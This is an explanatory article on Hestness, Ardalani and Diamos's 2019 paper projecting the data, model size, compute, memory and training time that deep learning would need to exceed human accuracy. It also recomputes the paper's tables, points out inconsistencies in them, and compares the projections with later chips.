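# "Beyond Human-Level Accuracy" (2019): Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos on the data and compute that deep learning would need

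## The question the paper asked and the measurements behind it

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), by Joel Hestness, Newsha Ardalani and Gregory Diamos, estimates how much data, memory and computing time neural networks would need to exceed human accuracy on five tasks: predicting the next word of a text, predicting the next character, translating, recognising speech and classifying images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these gradually until the network does well on a set of examples. All three authors worked at Baidu Research, part of the Chinese search company Baidu. They presented the paper on 18 February 2019 in Washington, DC, at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv that September.

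"Beyond Human-Level Accuracy" appeared at a parallel programming conference, and its authors came from computer systems. Hestness wrote a doctoral thesis at Wisconsin on how processors of different kinds coordinate their work, according to a personal web page. Diamos led systems research at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab and had earlier worked on NVIDIA's Volta chip, according to a speaker biography from the conference organiser O'Reilly. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos asked what machines training would need if accuracy improves predictably with scale. For each task, they wanted to know the number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, such as an addition) and the memory footprint, which is the least memory that one training step needs. They also wanted to know how long one epoch, or full pass through the training set, would take on an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural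 networks.

Chip designers must commit to a design well before anyone trains a network on the chip, so they would like to know what future networks will look like. Nobody can predict new architectures (the arrangement of layers and connections in a network), because they depend on what the Baidu group had earlier described as "unreliable epiphany". Growth in data and model size, however, seemed to follow rules, so Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos held the architectures fixed and projected only the scale. The paper estimates how much data and compute the networks of about 2017 would need if nobody found better ones. Four of the five networks were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and were the standard for language before the transformer.

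### Learning curves and their three regions

The rules in question are learning curves. A learning curve, as Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, use the term, relates a model's performance on new examples to the size of its training set. (Many people also use the phrase for a plot of error against training time, which is a different thing.) The usual measure of performance is generalization error, the error on examples that the model did not see in training. Over a wide range, generalization error tends to follow a power law:

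error ≈ α · m^β_g

Here m is the amount of training data, α sets the height of the curve, and β_g is the data exponent, a negative number. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line with slope β_g, which is why researchers plot these curves on log-log axes. The closer β_g is to zero, the flatter the line and the less each extra example helps.

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) splits the learning curve of a real application into three regions, and the straight line holds only in the middle one, the power-law region. In the small-data region before it, the model has too little data to do better than guessing. The paper's image classifiers, which had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, stayed there until they had roughly 25 pictures of each kind. Below that they were wrong about 99.9% of the time, as a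 random guesser would be. In the irreducible-error region after it, some error remains however much data and computation one adds, partly because the task is ambiguous and partly because people have mislabelled some of the examples.

The Baidu group reached this third region only on toy problems, but expected it on the real tasks too. This makes extrapolation difficult, because one can't tell from the straight part of a curve where it will bend.

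### The 2017 measurements

The 2019 projections rest on the curves in that 2017 study, whose nine authors all worked at Baidu and included the three who wrote the later paper. They took an architecture with the best published results, or close to them, shuffled its training set and cut out shards that roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%) across two to three orders of magnitude. They evaluated every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard. On the smallest shard, they searched over depths and widths for the network that did best. For each larger shard, they guessed how much bigger the network should be, trained a range of candidates around that guess, usually varying the batch size and learning rate as well, and kept the best one. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

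Searching for a new best model at each dataset size matters because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A curve for either network alone would suggest that more data stops helping, even though error keeps falling for much longer when the best model is used at each dataset size.

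The table gives the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured for these best-fit curves. The last two columns are arithmetic on the exponent.

| Task | Measure of error | Data exponent β_g | Cut in error from doubling the data | Growth in data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225× |
| Word language model | cross-entropy | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000× |
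| Character language model | cross-entropy | about −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600× |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | top-1 error | −0.309 | 19% | 9.4× |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | about −0.30 | 19% | 10× |

Doubling the data multiplies the word model's error by 2^−0.066, or 0.955, a fall of about 4.5%. For images the factor is 2^−0.309, or 0.807, a fall of about 19%. The difference compounds, so halving the error would take about 36,000 times as much data for the word model and about 9 times as much for the image classifier. The 36,000 is an extrapolation and not a forecast, because the word model's error may have a floor above the halfway point. That error is cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually came next, measured in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It includes whatever is truly unpredictable in the text,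 which more data cannot remove, and this part may well be more than half of the loss that the models had reached.

The table's rows also aren't a clean ranking of which tasks networks learn fastest, because the exponent depends on how one counts errors, even for the same networks and pictures. Under "top-1" error, a classifier is wrong unless its first choice is right. If a right answer anywhere in its first five choices is enough, the exponent becomes −0.488, and with cross-entropy it is −0.35.

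The translation figure is also less certain than the others. Networks of fixed size gave exponents of −0.360 and −0.300, with an added constant for the error at which they ran out of capacity. The group expected the exponent of the best-fit curve to settle at −0.128 when projected forward.

At the largest shards, the errors generally drifted above the line. For word models, this began at about 10% of the Billion Word data set, a standard collection of English text. Hestness and colleagues took the drift as a sign of poor tuning, and when they put more work into batch sizes and learning rates, the word models' errors returned to the line or just above it. That supports their explanation for the word models. They did less of this tuning in the other tasks, so their claim that more tuning would bring those errors back to the line has less support.

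### What moves the curve, and how fast models grow

The later projections also relied on the 2017 study's finding that better architectures and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) seemed to shift the curve up or down without changing its slope, which means they changed α in the formula but not β_g. For word models, the group compared long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common kind of recurrent network, with recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. The slopes were nearly identical. Going from two LSTM layers to four made accuracy about 1.5% worse but didn't change the slope. Two dissimilar speech recognisers had slopes of −0.299 and −0.296. For character models, replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimizer lowered the whole curve by about 5%.

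This finding came from a handful of architectures, most of them recurrent, and later researchers tested it on others. If it holds, it partly justifies ignoring future architectures, because the slope measured today will still apply to them. But a new architecture can still shift the curve, and on a flat curve a small shift is equivalent to a large increase in data. At an exponent of −0.094, a 5% drop in error is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much data. At −0.066, an architecture that lowered the loss by 20% would be equivalent to using roughly 29 times as much. A projection that holds α fixed leaves out these gains.

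The other finding was that the best model size grows more slowly than the data. It too follows a power law:

parameters ≈ σ · m^β_p

The constant σ corresponds to α in the equation for error, and β_p is the model-size exponent. The exponent was about 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs on words, so doubling the data required about 61% more parameters. For image classifiers it was 0.573, which meant about 49% more. Character models had exponents of 0.78 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.92 with Adam, and the Adam models needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The choice of optimizer barely changed the slope of the error curve, but it made a large difference to the size of the machine needed.

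### Earlier theory and earlier measurements

Theorists had expected much steeper learning curves. In *Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992), Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto considered a machine that learns to make decisions from t examples. If the examples are free of noise and only one setting of the parameters is correct, the error falls as 1/t, an exponent of −1. If a range of settings is correct, the exponent is −2. With noisy examples, the exponent is −1/2 for a deterministic machine, while the error of a machine that behaves randomly approaches a constant floor with exponent −1. In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), Amari proved that for noiseless two-way decisions a related measure of error falls as d/t, where d is the number of parameters, regardless of the architecture.

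The exponent of −1/2 is familiar from ordinary statistics. When someone estimates a coin's bias by counting heads, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so four times the data halves the error. The 2017 study includes a proof of this for a simple counting model. All the measured curves were flatter than an exponent of −1/2 would give, and the language curves were much flatter. Hestness and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suspected that the structure of each problem sets the exponent, and they asked theorists to look again.

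An answer for language did not come until 2026, when Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues published *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their derivation starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between tokens (words or pieces of words) that are n places apart falls roughly as n^−b. A model can use this correlation only where it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. The length of context the model can use therefore grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(2b). As the context length n increases, the excess uncertainty about the next token falls as n^−γ. Combining these two relationships gives a data exponent of −γ/(2b), and one can measure γ and b without fitting a learning curve.

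For a collection of simple children's stories, γ is 0.325 and b is 0.88, which gives an exponent of −0.185. For Wikipedia articles the result is −0.141. Both agree well with the learning curves of small transformers that the group trained. The theory does not account for Baidu's −0.066, which came from recurrent networks and a different body of text. The tests also covered only contexts of a few tens of tokens. Still, this is the first prediction of such an exponent for real text from the text's own statistics.

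Other researchers had measured learning curves at scale before Baidu. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four simple learners to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and they suggested that the field might do better to spend more of its money on data and less on algorithms. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, had already proposed a way to predict how good a classifier would become without training it on the full data set.

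The 2017 study added breadth by applying the same method across four fields. In *Scaling laws literature review*, Villalobos (2023) writes that the modern study of scaling laws "arguably" began with that study.

It also contained the plan for the 2019 paper. The group had hit the limits of its machines in every field. Most often the GPUs ran out of memory on the largest models, and the longest training runs took six weeks. Hestness and colleagues pointed out that the two curves could be used together to estimate the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. They thought hardware developers could use such estimates to decide what to build. Two years later Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos did the calculation, with a target accuracy for each of the five tasks.

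## From target accuracy to data and model size

To turn a target accuracy into an amount of data, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos ran the learning curve backwards. Suppose a network trained on m₁ examples has error ε₁, and someone wants to get the error down to ε₂. Both points lie on the same curve, so ε₁ ≈ α·m₁^β_g and ε₂ ≈ α·m₂^β_g. Dividing one by the other removes α and leaves the factor by which the data must grow:

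data multiplier = m₂ / m₁ = (ε₁ / ε₂)^(1/|β_g|)

The model-size curve then converts growth in data into growth in parameters, and its constant σ drops out in the same way:

model multiplier = (data multiplier)^β_p

So the multipliers depend only on the ratio between the current and the target error, and on the two exponents.

After training on 768 million words, the best published word model at the time had a loss of 3.37 nats per word, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 29 equally likely words. The target was 2.48 nats, or about 12 equally likely words. The ratio of the two losses is 1.359. Loss scales as data size to the power −0.066, so the data must grow by 1.359^(1/0.066), or about 104 times, which the paper rounds to 100. Model size scales as data size to the power 0.68, so the model must grow by 100^0.68, or about 23 times. The best word models had roughly a billion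 parameters, and the projected one has 23.8 billion, trained on 77 billion words.

The table covers all five tasks. The columns marked "recomputed" were calculated from the printed errors and exponents and do not come from the paper.

| Task | Best error then | Target | β_g | β_p | Data, published | Data, recomputed | Model, published | Model, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word model | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | −0.066 | 0.68 | 100× | 104× | 23× | 24× |
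| Character model | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | −0.092 | 0.89 | 971× | 836× | 456× | 399× |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | −0.128 | 0.68 | 750× | 750× | 90× | 90× |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | −0.291 | 0.54 | 33× | 19.5× | 6.6× | 5.0× |
| Image classification | 19.4% top-1 error | 5% | −0.309 | 0.57 | 81× | 80× | 12× | 12× |

The exponents affect the data requirement more than the size of the improvement does. The image target requires about 80 times the data for a 74% cut in error, while the word target requires even more for only a 26% cut in loss.

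In absolute terms, the character model would need 3.4 trillion characters and 146 billion parameters, and the translation model 97.4 billion word pieces and 18.9 billion parameters. The speech model would need only 727 million parameters and the image model 732 million. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos noted that Google had already trained image classifiers on 300 times as many images as earlier data sets held, well above the 81× in their table, and that it wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

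They also gave reasons to expect β_p to lie between 0.5 and 1. The upper limit is 1 because if a model had to grow as fast as its training set, one could just store the training set instead. The lower limit comes from a theoretical result that a network's capacity, the amount it can learn, grows with l·p·log p for a network of p parameters and depth l. They loosened this slightly by taking capacity to grow at most as the square of the parameter count, so parameters must grow at least as the square root of the data. The measured values are close to the lower limit for speech (0.54) and images (0.57), and close to the upper limit for the character model (0.89).

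### Two rows that do not add up

Recalculating reproduces three of the five published rows, within rounding, but not the speech row. Going from 9.5% to 4% with an exponent of −0.291 takes 19.5 times the data, while the published multiplier of 33 would fit a target of about 3.4%. Perhaps the target changed late and the multiplier wasn't updated. The projected speech model also uses the 33× figure, and would have about 545 million parameters instead of 727 million if the target really was 4%.

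The character row has a smaller problem with the exponent. The printed −0.092 gives 836×, while −0.09 gives exactly the published 971×. With the printed α, −0.09 also reproduces the starting error of 1.30 bits, while −0.092 gives 1.24, so the calculation almost certainly used −0.09. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues had measured in 2017, −0.0936 and −0.0954, would give about 745× and 660×. All four exponents are reasonable descriptions of the same networks, yet the largest multiple is nearly 50% greater than the smallest. Because the calculation divides by a small exponent, a 2% change in β_g, which would hardly show on a graph, changes the answer by about 16%.

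The character model's σ also doesn't match its published parameter count. If σ is read in millions of parameters, it gives the published counts in the other four rows, but in the character row it gives 1.7 trillion, about twelve times the published 146 billion. The printed σ also implies that the best character model of the time had 3.7 billion parameters, while the published figures imply about 320 million, so a misprint in σ seems more likely than an error in the projection. The multiplier of 456 is unaffected because σ cancels.

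### Where the targets came from

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos set their targets by asking deep learning experts what accuracy would be desirable in a product and by consulting earlier studies that estimated the irreducible error. They cited no source for the translation target of 12%, so it is presumably expert opinion. For speech, they cited a 2017 Microsoft report on a system for transcribing conversation, but did not explain how they derived the target of 4% of characters from it.

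Both language targets cite Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Shannon wanted to know the entropy of English, meaning the average uncertainty about the next letter for an ideal predictor, and used a person as the predictor. The subject saw some text and guessed the next letter, then kept guessing until right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100 and the second guess another 7 times. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy in bits lies between two sums:

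Σ i·(q_i − q_(i+1))·log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i·log₂ q_i

The upper limit holds because an identical twin of the subject, making the same guesses, could recover every letter from the list of guess numbers, so the list contains the same information as the text. The limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error and thought that context longer than 100 letters might lower the entropy further. Later work narrowed the range only slightly. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that Cover and King used a gambling method in 1978 to lower the upper limit for the same text to 1.25.

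The character target of 0.70 therefore sits near the bottom of a wide range, and the projection is very sensitive to the choice of target. With the printed exponent, a target of 1.0 bit needs 17 times the data, 0.8 needs about 200 times, 0.7 needs 836 times, and 0.6 needs about 4,500 times. Shannon's own summary was "of the order of one bit per letter". If the Baidu group had used one bit, the character model would have had the smallest data multiplier in the table instead of the largest.

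Shannon's alphabet also had only 27 symbols (the letters and a space), while the character networks of 2017 had to predict 98, including digits and common symbols, so 0.70 is harder for them to reach than it looks.

The word target is at about the same level as the character target. A loss of 2.48 nats per word is 3.58 bits. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, which makes this 0.80 bits per letter, or 0.65 counting the space after each word. By the same conversion, the word model of the time was already at 0.9 to 1.1 bits, while the character model was at 1.30. The conversion is rough because the two kinds of model handle rare words differently. Still, a good part of the 971× seems to reflect how far character networks trailed word networks, not how far the best language models of the day were from the target.

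### The 5% image target

For images, the paper cites *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues measured how well people sort images into the competition's 1,000 categories. One annotator had an error of 5.1% and another 12.0%. These are top-5 errors, which count an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos start from a top-1 error of 19.4%, and their exponent of −0.309 is also for top-1 error. They seem to have used a human score for top-5 error, which is an easier test, as their target for top-1 error.

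The 5.1% comes from an annotator who had trained on the validation images and, as *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes, used an interface that showed 13 example pictures for each category. An untrained person does worse, partly because they may not know that a category exists.

Machines had already passed the human score on ImageNet when measured by top-5 error. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published result to do so, in February 2015, and warned that this did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning competition entry had a top-5 error of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. By this measure, the field needed no more data to reach human accuracy on ImageNet. The 81× figure is for a level of top-1 accuracy for which *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* has no human measurement.

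### The missing floor

A more serious problem is that the formula is inconsistent with the language targets. The group chose those targets by trying to estimate the irreducible error, but then used a curve that never levels off to calculate how much data would be needed to reach them. Under error ≈ α·m^β_g, enough data brings the error arbitrarily close to zero, even for partly unpredictable text.

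As a toy example, suppose the word model's loss has a floor of 2.0 nats, so that loss = 2.0 + a·m^−b, a form that later scaling-law studies often used. More data can then remove only 1.37 of the starting 3.37 nats. For this curve to have the same slope as the paper's at the starting point, b must be 0.066 × 3.37/1.37, or 0.1624. Getting to 2.48 means shrinking the removable part from 1.37 to 0.48, a factor of 2.85, which takes 2.85^(1/0.1624), or about 640, times as much data. The floor therefore raises the data multiplier from 104 to about 640, and the model size from 23.8 billion parameters to about 84 billion. With a floor of 1.0 the data multiplier would be about 150, and with a floor of 2.3 about 5,300. If the floor is 2.48 or higher, no amount of data will reach the target.

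The 2017 measurements are some evidence against a floor of 2.0. With that floor, the slope would have flattened from about −0.110 on the smallest shard of text to −0.072 on the largest, but the word models stayed close to a single slope of −0.066. A floor of 1.0 would be much harder to notice, since the slope would only go from −0.077 to −0.068. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 2017 networks chose among only the 10,000 most frequent words to save computation, so their floor may differ from the floor for the larger vocabulary of the best published models. A floor could also account for any drift that remained on the larger shards after tuning.

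Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos included the irreducible region in their sketch of a learning curve, but said they were projecting from the power-law region, "where most existing large-scale data applications are currently". That was a fair description of 2019, and it justifies the slope at the start of the projection, but not keeping that slope all the way to a target chosen for being near the lowest achievable error. The language multipliers are best read as lower estimates for networks of that kind, because any irreducible error above zero, with the same starting slope, increases the data required.

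### What became of the targets

The image target is the easiest to check, because researchers still report top-1 error on the same validation images. *OmniVec* (2023), a network trained on images, video, sound, text and other kinds of data, reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the best earlier system in its comparison. Its error of 7.6% is well below 19.4% but still above the 5% target.

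The remaining gap probably has more to do with the labels than with the networks. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to re-examine all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. By their count, the original label is a correct answer for 43,964 images, so a classifier that never made a mistake could agree with the original labels on at most 88% of the images, an error of at least 12%.

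*OmniVec* did better than that. If the new annotations are right, it must have matched the wrong original label on more than 2,000 pictures. This is possible if the mistakes follow a pattern that a network can learn from the training labels, such as labellers regularly confusing two similar kinds of snake. The scores that Volkov and colleagues report are consistent with this. General-purpose multimodal models gained 5 to 6 percentage points when scored on the corrected labels, while EVA-02, the strongest of the classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained 0.05 points.

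So a top-1 error of 5% on the original labels was a strange target, since a network could reach it only by learning to reproduce the labellers' errors. On pictures with a single category and a correct original label, EVA-02 is wrong 3.1% of the time, which would meet the target. That subset is somewhat easier than the full set, though, because the pictures with disputed labels also tend to be the difficult ones.

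The other targets are harder to check, because results for later systems usually use different metrics and data. Modern language models predict pieces of words, and their loss per piece depends on how long the pieces are. Dividing the loss in nats by ln 2 and by the average number of characters per piece converts it to bits per character, but the result still depends on the text. News, computer code and encyclopedia articles are not equally predictable, and the training data of a model trained on much of the web may include the test text. A figure below 0.70 bits per character on other text would therefore not show that a model had met the 2019 target. A proper test would use the same held-out news text, with the same treatment of rare words and punctuation.

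Speech has a similar problem. The 9.5% and the 4% are percentages of wrong characters, but speech researchers more often count wrong words, and one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. Recordings also differ, so a low error rate on someone reading aloud in a quiet room is little evidence of accuracy on a noisy telephone call. In translation, the paper counted word pieces that differ from a reference translation. A good translator who chooses different words from the reference scores badly on that measure, so there is a minimum error that even good translations can't avoid, and nobody knows whether 12% is above it.

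## From model size to computation, memory and training time

With a model size and an amount of data for each task, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos still needed the cost of a training step, in which a network processes a batch of samples and then adjusts its parameters. A sample is one picture, one recording or one stretch of text. For a network of p parameters and a batch of b samples, they used three formulas:

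FLOPs per sample ≈ γ · p

bytes moved per step ≈ λ · p + μ · b · √p

memory footprint ≈ δ · p

The Greek letters are constants that differ between tasks. The formula for bytes has two terms because a chip moves two kinds of data. The λ term covers the parameters, which the chip must fetch and update whatever the batch size. The μ term covers activations, the intermediate results that layers pass to one another. Their volume depends on the batch size and the width of the layers, and width grows roughly as the square root of the parameter count.

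To find the constants, the group trained real networks in TensorFlow, Google's software for building them, and used a modified profiler to record the arithmetic and memory traffic of 100 to 500 randomly chosen steps. They averaged the measurements because sentences and recordings vary in length, so some steps need more arithmetic and memory traffic than others. Above about 30 to 100 million parameters, the FLOPs grew linearly with model size in all five tasks.

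They couldn't measure memory this way for large networks. Their GPU had 12 GB, and once a network filled 80% of it, TensorFlow began moving data to the computer's main memory. So they wrote Catamount, an open-source tool that takes the list of operations in a network and derives formulas for the computation and memory required, with the sizes left as symbols. Anyone can then put in the dimensions of a network far too large to run. To calculate the memory footprint, Catamount goes through the operations in order and tracks which intermediate results later operations will still use.

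### Six FLOPs per parameter per word

For a word model built from LSTM layers, one can derive γ by hand. With l layers of h units each and a vocabulary of v words, the number of parameters is

p ≈ 8h²l + 2hv

The first term is for the recurrent layers. The second is for a lookup table that turns each word into h numbers, and an output layer of the same size that scores every word in the vocabulary. For each word of text, the network uses every weight in the recurrent and output layers once, in one multiplication and one addition. The lookup needs no arithmetic. Over a sequence of q words, the forward pass, which produces the predictions, therefore takes

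forward FLOPs ≈ q · (16h²l + 2hv)

As h grows, the h² terms dominate and the ratio of FLOPs to parameters tends to 2q, or 2 FLOPs per parameter per word. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much as the forward pass and adds another 4. The total is 6 FLOPs per parameter per word. (Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used the same factor for transformers in 2020.)

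| Task | FLOPs per parameter per sample (γ) | Parameter traffic, bytes per parameter (λ) | Activation traffic (μ) | Footprint, bytes per parameter (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word model | 481 | 1,755 | 30,784 | 11.9 |
| Character model | 900 | 3,510 | 102,980 | 12.5 |
| Translation | 149 | 533 | 22,653 | 10.3 |
| Speech recognition | 775 | 3,100 | 162,750 | 32.9 |
| Image classification | 1,111 | 66.7 | 268,862 | 42.6 |

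The character networks read 150 characters per sample, and 6 × 150 gives the 900 FLOPs per parameter in the table. The word model's 481 fits sequences of 80 words, but the paper doesn't state that length, so the character model is the better confirmation of the factor of 6. Speech networks ran for 300 time steps but used only 775 FLOPs per parameter, presumably because pooling layers shorten the sequence before it reaches the later layers.

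The λ column shows why the group worried about recurrent networks. Dividing λ by the sequence length gives about 22 bytes per parameter per word and 23 per character, or between five and six 32-bit numbers. A recurrent network has to finish each word before starting the next, so the chip has to read the same weights from memory again for every word. An image classifier applies each weight at many places in a picture at once, and its parameter traffic per sample is about 26 times lower than the word model's for a network of the same size.

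### The time for one epoch

The ratio of arithmetic to traffic, in FLOPs per byte, is the operational intensity. It determines which part of a chip sets the pace. In a Roofline estimate, a step takes as long as the slower of the two:

step time = max(FLOPs / achievable FLOP/s, bytes / achievable bytes per second)

The target chip resembled NVIDIA's V100, with a peak of 15.67 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 898 GB/s. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos assumed that training could reach 80% of the peak FLOP/s and 70% of the memory bandwidth. For this part of the calculation, they also assumed that the chip had unlimited memory.

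A training step of the projected word model takes 1,444 trillion FLOPs and moves 41.5 TB of data. The arithmetic takes 115 seconds and the memory traffic takes 66, so the step takes the longer of the two times, 115 seconds. With fewer than about 73 sequences in the batch, the memory traffic would take longer than the arithmetic. The group chose 128 sequences because near 73, many individual operations are still limited by memory even when the step as a whole is not, and the chip loses 40% of its throughput.

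| Task | Parameters | Batch | Trillion FLOPs per step | Memory footprint | Step time | One epoch on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word model | 23.8 billion | 128 | 1,444 | 272 GB | 115 s | 31,000 days (84 years) |
| Character model | 146 billion | 96 | 12,618 | 1,703 GB | 1,007 s | 3.5 million days (9,600 years) |
| Translation | 18.9 billion | 96 | 499 | 185 GB | 39.8 s | 16,000 days (44 years) |
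| Speech recognition | 727 million | 128 | 72 | 30 GB | 5.8 s | 93 days |
| Image classification | 732 million | 32 | 28 | 34 GB | 2.3 s | 84 days |

Using about 100 chips, which was already becoming common practice, would bring an epoch of the image or speech model under a day, but an epoch of the character model would take five weeks even on 100,000 chips working together without any loss. In *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters*, a talk at an NVIDIA conference, Diamos (2019) nevertheless described some open problems as beyond any individual computer but within reach of the world's largest machines.

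The word model's epoch time of 84 years is inconsistent with the other figures in its row. At 115 seconds a step, 84 years (31,000 days) is enough for about 3 billion sequences. The training set has 77 billion words, or about 26 per sequence, but the time per step assumes 80. With 80 words in every sequence, an epoch would take about 27 years, so the published figure may be about three times too long. Perhaps the group counted one sentence per sequence, since 26 words is a plausible length for a sentence of news. If every sentence were padded to 80 words, an epoch would take 84 years, but two thirds of the arithmetic would be on padding. For the character model, the same check gives 118 characters per sample instead of 150. With 150, an epoch would take about 7,500 years.

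For translation, the constants in the first table give 270 trillion FLOPs per step, but the projection is 499 trillion. The projected memory traffic is also about 1.8 times what the formula gives, while the projected footprint roughly matches it. This would happen if the projection used longer sentences than the measurements did.

The assumed speed of 15.67 trillion FLOP/s is a larger source of uncertainty. It is the V100's rate for 32-bit numbers, but NVIDIA also listed 125 trillion FLOP/s for the chip's tensor cores, which multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers. The paper mentions low precision only as a way to save memory, and describes it as still difficult to use in training.

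If 16-bit numbers halved the memory traffic, tensor cores would make the word model 3.5 times faster, not eight times. Memory access would still take 33 seconds per step, while arithmetic would take 14 seconds at 80% of the tensor cores' peak speed. An eightfold speed-up would require a batch of about 300 sequences.

### Fitting the word model into a week

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos then asked what it would take to train the word model at one epoch per seven days. They first switched to a "projected" LSTM, which shrinks the output of the last recurrent layer so that the output layer needs much less computation. Together with a change of vocabulary, this cut the time per training step from 115 seconds to 9.89 seconds, and the time per epoch to 2,707 days.

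The next change made the estimate worse but more realistic. The Roofline calculation assumes that a chip reads each input of a matrix multiplication from memory once. In practice the matrices are much larger than the 6 MB cache, the small fast memory on the chip itself, so the chip processes them in tiles and has to read many of the numbers again. Adding this traffic raised the epoch to 4,671 days and cut utilization, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that does useful work, from 80% to 46%. On hardware that the group could test, it also reduced the largest prediction error from 42% to 15%. (The paper's table prints 4,071 days, but that would mean a utilization of 53%. Only the 4,671 in the text fits the 46%.)

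| Stage | Chips | Memory needed per chip | Days per epoch | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected LSTM, best case | 1 | 114 GB | 2,707 | 80% |
| With cache effects | 1 | 114 GB | 4,671 | 46% |
| Data parallelism, larger version | 1,024 | 126 GB | 6.2 | 34% |
| Data parallelism, smaller version | 512 | 126 GB | 11.1 | 38% |
| Smaller version, layers split over 4 chips | 2,048 | 17 to 60 GB | 7.2 | 14.5% |
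| The same, lookup table divided | 2,048 | 31 to 32 GB | 7.2 | 14.5% |

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the network, processes its own part of the batch and then exchanges its proposed changes with the others. With 1,024 chips, this method would meet the deadline. It would need a batch of 131,072 sequences, about four times the largest used in earlier work, but the group thought future techniques might make a batch of that size possible. However, each chip would need 126 GB of memory, and the target chip had 32 GB.

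So they took the version with 512 copies and divided each copy among four chips, one for each layer. This quadrupled the number of chips but made training only about 1.5 times faster. The lookup table alone still took up nearly 60 GB, so they cut it into three pieces and put two of them on the chips with spare memory, which was just enough to make the network fit.

The final design uses 2,048 chips at 14.5% of their capacity, mostly because no single chip could hold the network. These times seem to assume 26 words per sequence, as before. If the sequences actually held 80 words, the epoch would take a little over two days, or a much smaller cluster could meet the deadline, but the network would still not fit on one chip.

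### The hardware advice

The paper therefore advises chip designers to pay more attention to recurrent networks and to give accelerators much more memory and larger on-chip caches. More memory would avoid the wasteful split by layers, and a larger cache would avoid reading the same numbers repeatedly. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos did not expect designers to follow this advice, because new chips were designed to do as much arithmetic as possible. They thought this philosophy "unlikely to trade die area for memory channels (capacity) or caches".

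Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, had shown the 2017 Baidu curves a year earlier in a talk, *Scaling of Machine Learning* (2018), and drawn a different lesson from them. The talk recommended training on more GPUs and shrinking networks by using fewer weights and fewer bits per weight. One of Dally's figures does support the case for caches. Reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, compared with 50 from memory elsewhere on the processor chip and 5 from memory right beside the arithmetic units.

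Later chips had more cache and more main memory. The V100 had a 6 MB second-level cache (Larkin 2018, *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*). Its successor, the A100, had 40 MB, the H100 had 50 MB and the B200 had 126 MB (Chips and Cheese, *Nvidia’s B200*). The B200's cache is thus 21 times the size of the V100's. The B200 also has up to 180 GB of main memory (NVIDIA, *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*). NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, in full production in 2026, has 288 GB, which is nine times the paper's 32 GB and just enough for the 272 GB that the original word model needed. Google's training chip of the same year, the TPU 8t, has 216 GB of main memory and 128 MB of on-chip memory (Gupta and Mugazambi 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

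The paper was wrong that designers wouldn't spend chip area on caches, but right that they would keep giving priority to arithmetic. Between the V100 and Rubin, the peak rate for 16-bit numbers rose 32-fold, from 125 to 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, while memory bandwidth rose about 21-fold and capacity ninefold. Rubin therefore has less than a third as much memory capacity per FLOP/s as the V100. Memory bandwidth would still limit training of the projected word model. At Rubin's peak rates, an epoch with a batch size of 128 would need about a month for the arithmetic and three months for the memory traffic, even with 16-bit numbers.

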